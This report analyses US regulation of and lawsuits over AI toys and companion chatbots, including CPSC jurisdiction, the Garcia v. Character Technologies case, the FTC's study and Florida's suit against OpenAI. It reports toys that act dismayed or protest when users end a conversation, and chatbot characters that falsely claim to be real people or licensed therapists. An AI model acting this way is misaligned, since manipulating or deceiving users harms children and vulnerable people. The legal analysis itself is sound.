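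Kumma, a $99 bear, did worst. It gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, according to Combs (2025). Some of the toys acted dismayed when a researcher tried to end the conversation.

Kumma's maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, and OpenAI both acted without an order from any agency. FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys, carried out an internal safety audit and changed the bear. Michigan Public (2025) reported within days of the findings that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy as a customer for violating OpenAI's policies.

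Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven toys the following year. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house and a step-by-step guide to lighting a match. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, told a researcher where to look for bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. It also gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after the 2025 tests.

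The tests show what these toys can say but don't measure how often a child would hear it. The researchers were adults looking for failures, and seven toys are a small sample when campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's U.S. site alone. But the panda and the bunny became less reliable in longer conversations, and a lonely child may well talk to a toy for longer than a researcher would.

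### A bear with a bad battery

A talking toy bear is plainly a consumer product under the Consumer Product Safety Act. The Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof, produced or distributed" for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's "personal use, consumption or enjoyment," whether in a home, a school, "in recreation, or otherwise," according to JD Supra's *Who Regulates Your Products*.

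An AI toy for young children is also a children's product, so it must meet stricter rules, including testing by an independent laboratory. The text of the act on GovInfo lists the factors that determine whether a product qualifies, including whether consumers commonly recognize it as intended for a child of 12 or younger. A seller therefore can't avoid these rules just by labeling a plush rabbit "16+." Campaigners found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the age range as 16 to 18.

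Suppose a company has sold 20,000 talking bears at $99 each. The batteries in some of them overheat, and thirty parents write in about scorched fur, but nobody has been hurt.

The company must tell the CPSC anyway, because the reporting duty in Section 15(b) of the act covers defects that could create a substantial hazard. Under the agency's regulations, a seller has 24 hours to report, though one that is unsure may first investigate for about ten working days. Whether the hazard is substantial depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk. A fire risk in a toy that children take to bed would almost certainly qualify. A recall that refunded every buyer would cost the company $1.98 million, and it could also owe penalties if it knowingly failed to report.

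### The same bear and the matches

Suppose an AI toy bear has a safe battery, but when a four-year-old asks it where to find matches, it suggests the kitchen drawer and explains how to strike one. The child then burns her hand.

The bear is still a consumer product, and a burn is a physical injury. The dispute would be over whether the bear's answer counts as a product defect and whether it caused the burn. At a toy-industry trade fair in February 2026, the agency's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the CPSC "is not a content regulator." He said it had no authority over mental or emotional harm, or over physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation" (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*).

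Much depends on whether "physical" describes "operation" as well as "characteristics." If it does, the agency can deal with a bear that overheats or sheds small parts, but not with one that gives dangerous advice. If it doesn't, the burn may be covered, because talking is part of the bear's operation. Feldman probably meant the first, narrower reading, given his remark about content.

The CPSC's regulations offer some support for a broader reading of its authority. Under them, a product's warnings or instructions can make it defective even if it is otherwise well made, so words already count as part of a product for some purposes. The agency has also required since the 1990s that disposable lighters be difficult for small children to operate, which makes manufacturers responsible for guarding against a child's predictable misuse.

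A toy company would have reasonable answers to both points. The regulation on instructions covers how to use the product itself, and the bear was explaining how to use a separate product, matches. The lighter rule governs the product that makes the flame. The company could also blame whoever left matches within reach and argue that the government may not punish speech. But it built the bear to answer very young children's questions, so it could hardly call the child's question, or her acting on the answer, unforeseeable. A court could rule either way, but with a transcript of step-by-step instructions and a label reading "ages 3 and up," the CPSC would have a respectable case.

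The commission would have a much weaker case against a toy that talks about sex. The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A disturbing conversation causes none of these unless it makes a child ill, and Feldman has good reason to call jurisdiction over psychological harm a novel expansion of the agency's mandate. Congress would have to extend the act to cover such harm.

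The definition of a consumer product has limits even for physical hazards. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company*, a federal appeals court considered whether a house's aluminum wiring system was a consumer product, since the alleged fire hazard came from improper design and not from a defective part. The talking bear avoids that problem because it is sold as a single article. The same chatbot offered only as an app lacks that advantage, which matters for the companion chatbots that older children use.

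### Privacy and the FTC

Some of PIRG's findings are a better fit for the FTC. The Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, unexpectedly photographed a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on, though the company claimed this setting would prevent new photos. The FTC could treat that as an ordinary deception case. The agency also enforces COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, which generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13. The Ropet toy and the stuffed rocket both listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on.

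The FTC could likewise charge a seller that called its toy safe for three-year-olds without testing what the toy would say about matches. The agency would not need to decide whether speech can be a product defect. As with DoNotPay, though, an order might stop only the safety claim and leave the toy on sale.

### Congress, the states and the shops

In January 2026, three Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Edward Markey, asked the CPSC to protect children from AI products and to reply by January 31. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026), their letter raised concerns that AI toys might inhibit creativity, disrupt children's understanding of healthy relationships and collect sensitive information even when they appear to be off. Nearly all of these concerns fall outside the CPSC's authority as Feldman described it on February 16. The Senate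 Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* also calls on manufacturers to reduce the risks before they market the toys to young children. Requiring this would probably take a new law, and Congress does not appear to have passed one.

A California law signed in September 2026 bans the manufacture and sale of certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027. New York's ban covers toys for children 12 and younger and lasts five years from February 22. Both bans take effect after the Christmas season (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

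Retailers acted sooner. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by November 20, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Three days later, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Amazon then removed toys from eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, and said that sellers of AI toys must get its approval in advance. eBay had not done the same by early December.

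The removals were indiscriminate and included Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. PIRG's researchers did find that parents could turn the Miko 3's chatbot off entirely and that the robot protested less than before when users ended a conversation.

A delisting also does less than a recall, and it does nothing for people who already bought the bunny. Once a company recalls a product with the CPSC, federal law forbids anyone to sell it, and owners normally get a repair, a replacement or a refund. The campaigners had asked for refunds and warnings to existing owners, but no retailer is known to have agreed.

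### The commission since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump fired three of the CPSC's five commissioners, all Democrats: Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. The Consumer Product Safety Act allows a president to remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he cited neither. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them in June. On July 23, the Supreme Court suspended their reinstatement while the case continued, with its three liberal justices dissenting. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner, the Court took up the wider question of whether Congress can protect such officials from dismissal.

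Douglas Dziak, one of the two remaining Republicans, left that August, and Feldman then ran the agency alone for about a year. According to National Law Review, the two had voted before Dziak left to delegate the commission's powers to the chairman and staff, and Feldman argued that the act allows this for everything except certain subpoenas. Two new commissioners took office in August and September 2026, and CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced that they had restored the quorum.

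The administration also wants to abolish the commission as a separate agency and give its work to an assistant secretary in the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC* reports a request for $135 million, about $16 million less than the year before, and 75 fewer staff. The administration repeated the proposal for 2027, and 139 organizations wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

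Staff numbers had been falling before the firings, but the agency has been smaller in the past. Claims Journal (2007) reported that it was down to about 400 full-time employees after cuts that began under President Reagan. The later figures in the table come from budget documents, as reported by the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* and Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). These figures are for full-time positions funded in a budget, so the number of people at work may be lower.

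| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | More than 800 | Claims Journal |
| 2007 | About 400 | Claims Journal |
| 2023 | 569 | Consumer Federation of America |
| 2024 | About 545 | Mondaq |
| 2025 | 534 | Mondaq |
| 2026 (requested) | 459 | Mondaq |
| 2027 (requested) | 459 | Product Safety Letter |

The proposed level is 19 percent below the 2023 level. But Feldman told the trade fair that the agency had issued a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025 and had recalled 26 million products.

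Feldman did not separate recalls from warnings in that total. In a recall, the company normally offers a remedy, but the CPSC can publish a warning by itself, often about a foreign seller that won't cooperate, and buyers may get nothing. He also gave no figure for civil penalties, which exceeded $125 million between 2021 and the firings, according to Consumer Reports.

### Whether law or staffing explains the inaction

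The CPSC does not appear to have recalled any toy because of what its chatbot said. The agency's narrow view of its own powers explains this better than its loss of staff. It issued 542 recalls and warnings in a year, and could have bought the seven toys PIRG tested for less than $3,500, even at the highest price PIRG found on Amazon. Feldman said the agency lacked the authority, and did not cite a staff shortage. He added that its approach was consistent with the administration's policy of promoting AI.

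He is probably right about the law on sexual or manipulative talk, and a fully staffed commission would face the same obstacle. But the limit on acting against advice about matches and knives is largely the agency's own choice, because it has a plausible argument for jurisdiction that it has never tested in court.

Feldman also said that the agency's data showed no real-world injuries from AI in toys. This is weak reassurance because the CPSC's main injury data come from hospital emergency rooms, where a doctor treating a child's burned hand would record the match but might never learn that a toy bear was involved. The toy companies are better placed to know, since they or their suppliers may have records of the conversations. But a company that accepts Feldman's reading has little reason to report a dangerous answer under Section 15(b).

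The firings may have mattered more than the staff cuts. At the FTC, two commissioners' dissents in the Rytr case became the agency's policy a year later. When Feldman announced his reading of the act, he was the CPSC's only commissioner, so no other commissioner could argue for a different one.

Staff losses are a more likely explanation for delays where nobody disputes the agency's power. Trista Hamsmith campaigned for a toy regulation after her 18-month-old daughter swallowed a button battery and died. CBS News' *A mom pushed for a toy regulation after her baby died* reports that the regulation has not moved forward, and that two former commissioners say the cuts have left consumers exposed.

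Feldman wants the industry to write the standards for AI toys, and Product Safety Letter (2026) listed AI in November among the subjects of the CPSC staff's recent work on voluntary standards. This could lead to a binding rule because, under a 2008 law, revisions to the industry's main toy standard, ASTM F963, become mandatory unless the CPSC objects that they do not improve safety. If the committee that writes the standard added a test for dangerous advice, every chatbot toy sold in the country might have to pass it. The CPSC would then need staff who can test a product that can answer the same question differently each time.

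## Companion chatbots as product, service or speech

A companion chatbot is software that plays a character, such as a friend, a lover or a therapist, and keeps up a personal conversation with the user. A chatbot built into a teddy bear is part of a consumer product. When the same chatbot is only an app, its legal category is open to dispute, and the category affects how hard it is to sue the company behind it.

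If a companion chatbot is a product, its maker can be strictly liable for a defect, meaning liable even if the maker was careful. If it is a service, an injured person generally has to prove that the provider was careless. If its words are protected speech, the First Amendment may defeat the claim in either case. State consumer-protection acts cover both goods and services, so a state suing under one of these acts doesn't have to show which the chatbot is, though it may still face a free-speech defense.

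### What Megan Garcia alleged

Character.AI is an app whose users chat with "characters" that imitate celebrities, fictional people and professionals. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded its maker, Character Technologies, after leaving Google in 2021. Megan Garcia, whose son had used the app, sued the company in October 2024. Her allegations appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on whether the suit could go ahead. The judge had to accept them as true at that stage, and they were never tested at trial.

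Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, at 14, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that turned romantic and sexual, and he also used one described as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His parents took him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after talking with one of the characters.

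The complaint blamed the company's design of the app, whose characters stuttered, displayed typing dots and often insisted that they were real people.

Garcia also sued the two founders and Google. According to her complaint, Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from such a system. Google later supplied computing power for Character.AI, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired the founders.

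According to an Associated Press report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety. PhoneArena reported that Google said it had no role in creating or managing the app.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was a service rather than a product. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and Garcia had not been present for the conversations.

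Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' right to buy beer. But she was not convinced that the app's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway answered that courts protect games because games communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) do the same.

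Conway also relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a social media platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage."

On the product question, Conway separated the Character.AI app from what its characters said. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they had refused to do so when families blamed video games for killings. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the plaintiff's complaint was that the app distracted the driver, not that it contained a harmful idea. Conway held that Character.AI was likewise a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." Her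 examples of design defects were the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable for supplying a component of the app and for aiding and abetting its maker. The aiding claim requires actual knowledge of wrongdoing, which Conway inferred from Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman objected on his blog that the court could not consider at this stage any evidence of what Google had done since 2021 to correct the problems.

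### Questions the ruling left open

Some of the reaction went further than the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, described the core issue as whether the language model is itself a defective product. Conway treated the app as a product for some claims and excluded claims about what its characters expressed, but she did not decide whether the model itself is a defective product. She also declined to decide, before either side had presented evidence, whether the First Amendment protects chatbots.

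Garcia still had to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her son's death. Other courts could also disagree with Conway, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

Defendants usually have to wait until a case ends before they can appeal a ruling like this one. Character Technologies wanted to appeal earlier, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported it in a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). No appeals court appears to have ruled on the case before it settled.

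A court filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed Garcia's settlement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

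*Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted the settlement with social media companies' decision to fight similar claims in court. By settling, both sides avoided an appeals ruling that might have exposed every maker of companion chatbots to liability or overturned Conway's decision. The settlement also ended the exchange of evidence, so the public did not learn what the company's records contained about teenagers' use of the app.

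### The case for speech

The best argument for protecting a chatbot's output rests on the reader's constitutional right to receive ideas. It does not require the chatbot to have rights, and Conway noted that it has none. Clay Calvert made a version of this argument in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He thought it surprising and unfortunate that comments, answers and questions put into words might not count as speech.

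Precedent also favors the company. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides, reproduces the defense's argument that courts had dismissed suits blaming music, movies, television and video games for harm to their audiences. FIRE, a free-speech group, called Conway's analysis of the issue "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defendants' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. If juries could award damages whenever a conversation went badly, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all, even with people who would benefit.

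The comparison with films and games is imperfect. Their makers finish them before release, and parents and critics can examine them. A companion chatbot writes each reply in response to what one user has just said, and usually nobody at the company sees the reply first.

But Barrett's question about human choice does not seem enough to deny all chatbot output First Amendment protection. Developers decide how characters should behave, users write many of the character descriptions, and readers can learn something from text that nobody planned. A court could accept that the output is speech and still allow some suits. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court rejected a young woman's free-speech defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to end his life. The harder question is how much protection this kind of speech deserves, and the company's analogies were of little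 help in answering it.

### The case for a product

Garcia's side compared the app to any other mass-produced item. A company designs it once and distributes it to millions of people who cannot inspect how it works, so the company is best placed to find and fix dangers. Courts have used the same reasoning to hold carmakers strictly liable. In her filings, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia argued that developers deliberately give chatbots human qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. Garcia (2025) also told a Senate committee about a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids." Building such a memory is a design choice by the company, separate from what any character says.

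Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as part of a trend, which began with social media lawsuits, of courts considering how software works and disregarding its content. This approach works for some of Conway's examples. Age checks and buttons for reporting problems operate the same way whether the characters discuss algebra or sex.

The distinction between expression and engineering works much less well for human mannerisms. Novelists also write stutters and hesitations to portray nervous people, and it is hard to call the same device expression in a book but engineering in an app. A filter for indecent content is a feature of the app, but the company would have to judge what the characters say to build it.

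Conway's reasoning on causation was also generous to Garcia. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects." But Sewell was 14 and the app was rated 12 and up, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have had to show that a safer design would have blocked all minors or changed how the characters behaved with them.

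### The case for a service

Software companies have usually succeeded in arguing that software is not a product, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing for other lawyers, call the prevailing theory. A California court concluded in 2023 that Facebook was closer to a service than a product because it connects its users. Character.AI also fits the description of a service reasonably well. It runs on remote computers, charges premium users $9.99 a month and produces something different for each user, as a tutor or a telephone helpline does.

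Treating a companion chatbot as a service could also be fairer to a new industry. No developer can make a language model wholly reliable, and under negligence law a company's liability depends on whether it took reasonable precautions given what it knew. Strict liability leaves less room for that defense. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* predicts that plaintiffs' lawyers will keep pushing for strict liability.

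Character Technologies would still have faced a negligence claim at this stage if its app had been classified as a service. The law does not ordinarily hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty to him. Conway agreed that they never had custody of him, but she let the negligence claim proceed because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The alleged warnings at Google would have been useful evidence on that claim. The choice between product and service therefore mattered less in this case than the free-speech defense, which could have ended the whole suit.

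### Deception by a character

Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer-protection act survived without any finding that the app was a product. She argued that the app misled users because some characters claimed to be real people and others presented themselves as licensed mental-health professionals. Conway found that Garcia had described deceptive conduct in enough detail. A private plaintiff must also show that the deception harmed someone. Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real, but not specifically that he believed the therapists were licensed, so her claim rested on how human the characters seemed.

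A state attorney general usually has less to prove, because the test under most state acts, as under Section 5, is whether a practice is likely to mislead people. If a character's profile reads "licensed therapist" and a line above the chat says that everything characters say is made up, that disclaimer would be as weak a defense as the drug chatbot's small type, especially if the app is aimed at teenagers.

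A company could still raise the First Amendment as a defense. The amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a false statement that the app is safe for 13-year-olds would be easy to challenge. A character's statement that it is a real doctor would be harder to challenge, because actors say the same thing in television dramas. The company's best defense would be that users knew they were taking part in a story, which the state could best rebut with evidence that some users did not.

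### The FTC's study

On September 10, 2025, the FTC began a 6(b) study of companion chatbots by sending orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who dissented in the Rytr case, had earlier called for a study of how these chatbots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

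The FTC asked about advertising, safety practices, the handling of personal data and harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how companies make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and enforce age limits. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* reports that the companies had 45 days to respond.

The study could produce evidence that never reached court because of the private settlements, such as how often a company's own tests found dangerous replies to children. The study cannot force a company to change its chatbot. The FTC also may not publish trade secrets, so a report would probably combine the companies' answers.

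According to a Verge article reprinted by techyes, the study was not tied to an enforcement action, but Commissioner Mark Meador said the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations found violations. Lennett noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the agency had set no timeline. Almost 15 months after the orders, the FTC does not appear to have published a report or sued any of the seven companies over companion chatbots.

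That is not unusually slow. The agency took almost four years to report on a similar study of social media and video companies that it began in 2020. It finished a study of AI partnerships in a year, but even a year is a long time for a teenager using one of these apps now.

Press reports did not identify the conduct at issue in the FTC's 2026 investigation of leading AI firms, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so there is no basis for attributing the investigation to the companion study.

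Advocacy groups had asked for enforcement before the study began. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two youth-oriented groups, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, filed an FTC complaint against Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In the 67-page complaint (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*), they accused Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging emotional dependence. That June, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained to the FTC and state officials about chatbots presented as therapists on Character.AI and on Meta's platform for making chatbots.

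The FTC does not have to act on such complaints and has announced no case in response to either. Italy's data-protection authority, by contrast, fined Replika's maker €5 million, partly because of weak age checks.

### State actions and the bankruptcy

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after the *Garcia* settlement became public. Attorney General Russell Coleman alleged that the company had marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation, and that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation,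 the maximum under Kentucky's consumer-protection act. No court is known to have ruled on the complaint.

Illinois and several other states began investigating the company after Garcia sued, and identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. States have also sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Some states have passed statutes written for companion chatbots, which apply whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. California's SB 243 requires safeguards and lets users sue over violations. New York has its own companion-chatbot law, and Mills adds Connecticut's SB 5. A company could challenge such laws on free-speech grounds, but a required notice that the user is talking to a machine is factual and would be fairly easy to defend.

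Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The statement does not separate operating costs from legal and regulatory costs, so it is weak evidence that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

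A bankruptcy filing freezes most suits against a company. Government enforcement suits can generally continue, but a state that wins money has to seek it alongside the other creditors. If a court counted each of 10,000 Kentucky children as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $20 million. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app with a cash bid of $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and certain legal claims. Kentucky also sued the founders, who might be able to pay, but it did not sue Google.

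Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale should include protections for children and for users' private conversations. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) acknowledges that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but warns that a buyer could reverse the change. The attorneys general reserved their states' right to object later and did not ask the court to block a sale.

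*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 48-page draft contract contains none of the states' nine conditions. Colin Adams, the company's chief executive, said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale includes about 21 million user accounts and is due before the court in December. Unless the judge adds the states' conditions to the sale order, the limits on minors will depend largely on the buyer keeping that commitment.

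## State lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users

Kentucky used its consumer-protection act against a company that filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Florida and eight other states have since sued OpenAI under theirs. OpenAI is valued at more than $850 billion and can afford to fight in court. The nine suits are the largest use so far of these acts against a leading AI developer.

According to PPC Land (2026), attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions had already written to OpenAI and 11 other AI companies in August 2025 to demand protections for children.

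### Florida's ten counts

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The first four of the complaint's ten counts are based on the state's consumer-protection act, and the other six on negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance.

| Count | Claim | Main allegation |
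|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | Too few warnings, age checks and safety tests; features that encourage compulsive use |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Take-it-or-leave-it terms for a dangerous service, even for children |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | False claims about safety, ability and testing |
| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | Personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent |
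| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Careless design, testing and marketing despite known dangers |
| 7 and 8 | Strict product liability | Defective design; failure to warn |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | False assurance that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Continuing harm to public health and safety |

Counts 7 and 8 require a court to treat ChatGPT as a product, an issue the *Garcia* case never resolved. The first four counts do not require this because Florida's act covers "any good or service."

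Florida, like North Carolina, has a looser test of unfairness than the FTC. The Florida Supreme Court has defined an unfair practice as one that offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. Under the federal test, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people outweighs the harm to a few. A Florida judge applying the state test might not have to weigh benefits. Uthmeier pleaded both tests, probably because a Florida appeals court has used the federal one.

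The second count looks weak. Florida courts find a bargain unconscionable only if one side had no meaningful choice and the contract terms unreasonably favor the other. To meet the second requirement, the state relies on misleading statements about safety and on missing safeguards, which are not contract terms.

### The safety claims

The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, which carries the words "Built with safety in mind," as Orlando Weekly reported. Florida's reply is "Not so." The state also calls several other messages false or misleading:

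- that safety is "core to our mission"
- that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default"
- that it can reliably carry out complex tasks, from running a farm to managing health care
- that it goes through adequate safety testing
- that it has human feelings, a message Florida finds in its first-person pronouns and emotional language.

Some of these examples are much stronger evidence of deception than others. A court might well dismiss "core to our mission" as puffery, because nobody can measure it. "Built with safety in mind" would be true if OpenAI's engineers had thought about safety at all. Few adults would take the word "I" in a chatbot's reply as proof that it has feelings, though a young child might.

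The promise about teenagers is much easier to test. Because it concerns safety, it would be presumed to matter to buyers under the FTC's approach. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check and that its parental controls worked only if a family linked accounts. If so, OpenAI could not reliably have turned on protections for teenagers "by default," because it did not know which users were teenagers.

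The claim about testing may be the easiest to prove from OpenAI's own records. Florida alleges that in 2024 the company cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to one week to launch a day before a Google announcement. According to the complaint, members of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed." A court could compare OpenAI's public statements about its testing with the testing it did, without deciding how a chatbot should talk.

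Florida's evidence on reliability is more mixed. The state cites a study in which people who used AI to interpret medical symptoms misdiagnosed themselves about as often as people who didn't. That undercuts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a tool for managing health care, but it is poor evidence of injury because the AI users were, on average, no worse off.

### Why Florida named Sam Altman

To hold Altman personally liable, Florida has to tie him to the decisions behind the company's conduct, because holding the top job is not enough. It alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, approved the unlawful conduct and profited from it. Its most specific allegation is that he overruled safety staff who had asked for more time to test GPT-4o. Florida says five people whose cases it describes used that model, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by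 suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

The complaint also devotes 31 paragraphs to Altman's career, from a location-sharing startup that he sold in 2012 to his brief removal in 2023 by OpenAI's board, which had concluded that he was "not candid" with it. Allegations that he misled directors might help Florida argue that he acted willfully, but they do not show that he misled anyone in Florida about ChatGPT. Nine of the ten counts name him. The exception is the fraud count, which would require the most direct proof of dishonesty and names only the companies.

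Suing an executive has practical advantages. A court order against Altman would still bind him if he moved to another company, and the state could collect any damages it won from him as well as from OpenAI.

### How many violations?

Florida's act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida would not need to prove intent to deceive.

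As in California, the total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has "millions" of users in the state, including "tens of thousands" under 13. The table uses the smallest round numbers that fit those descriptions, 2 million and 20,000, and assumes ten conversations per user.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of deceptive conduct listed in count 3 | 5 | $50,000 |
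| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |
| Each conversation | 20 million | $200 billion |

The same conduct could therefore cost OpenAI less than a junior lawyer's salary or more than a fifth of its valuation. A judge could award much less than the maximum, and OpenAI could challenge the larger totals under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. But the risk that a judge will count violations by user gives the company a strong reason to settle before that decision.

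### A federal standard without a federal claim

The fourth count relies on COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, but Florida disavows any federal claim and states that it brings the case "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida." Florida can rely on COPPA this way because a company that breaks another law against unfair or deceptive practices also breaks Florida's act, and the state seeks its remedy under that act.

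OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised a federal question. On July 10 Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send it back and award the state its legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The court sent the case back in September. It found that it had no jurisdiction over state claims based on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected "complete preemption," a doctrine under which federal law occupies a field so fully that courts treat any state claim there as federal.

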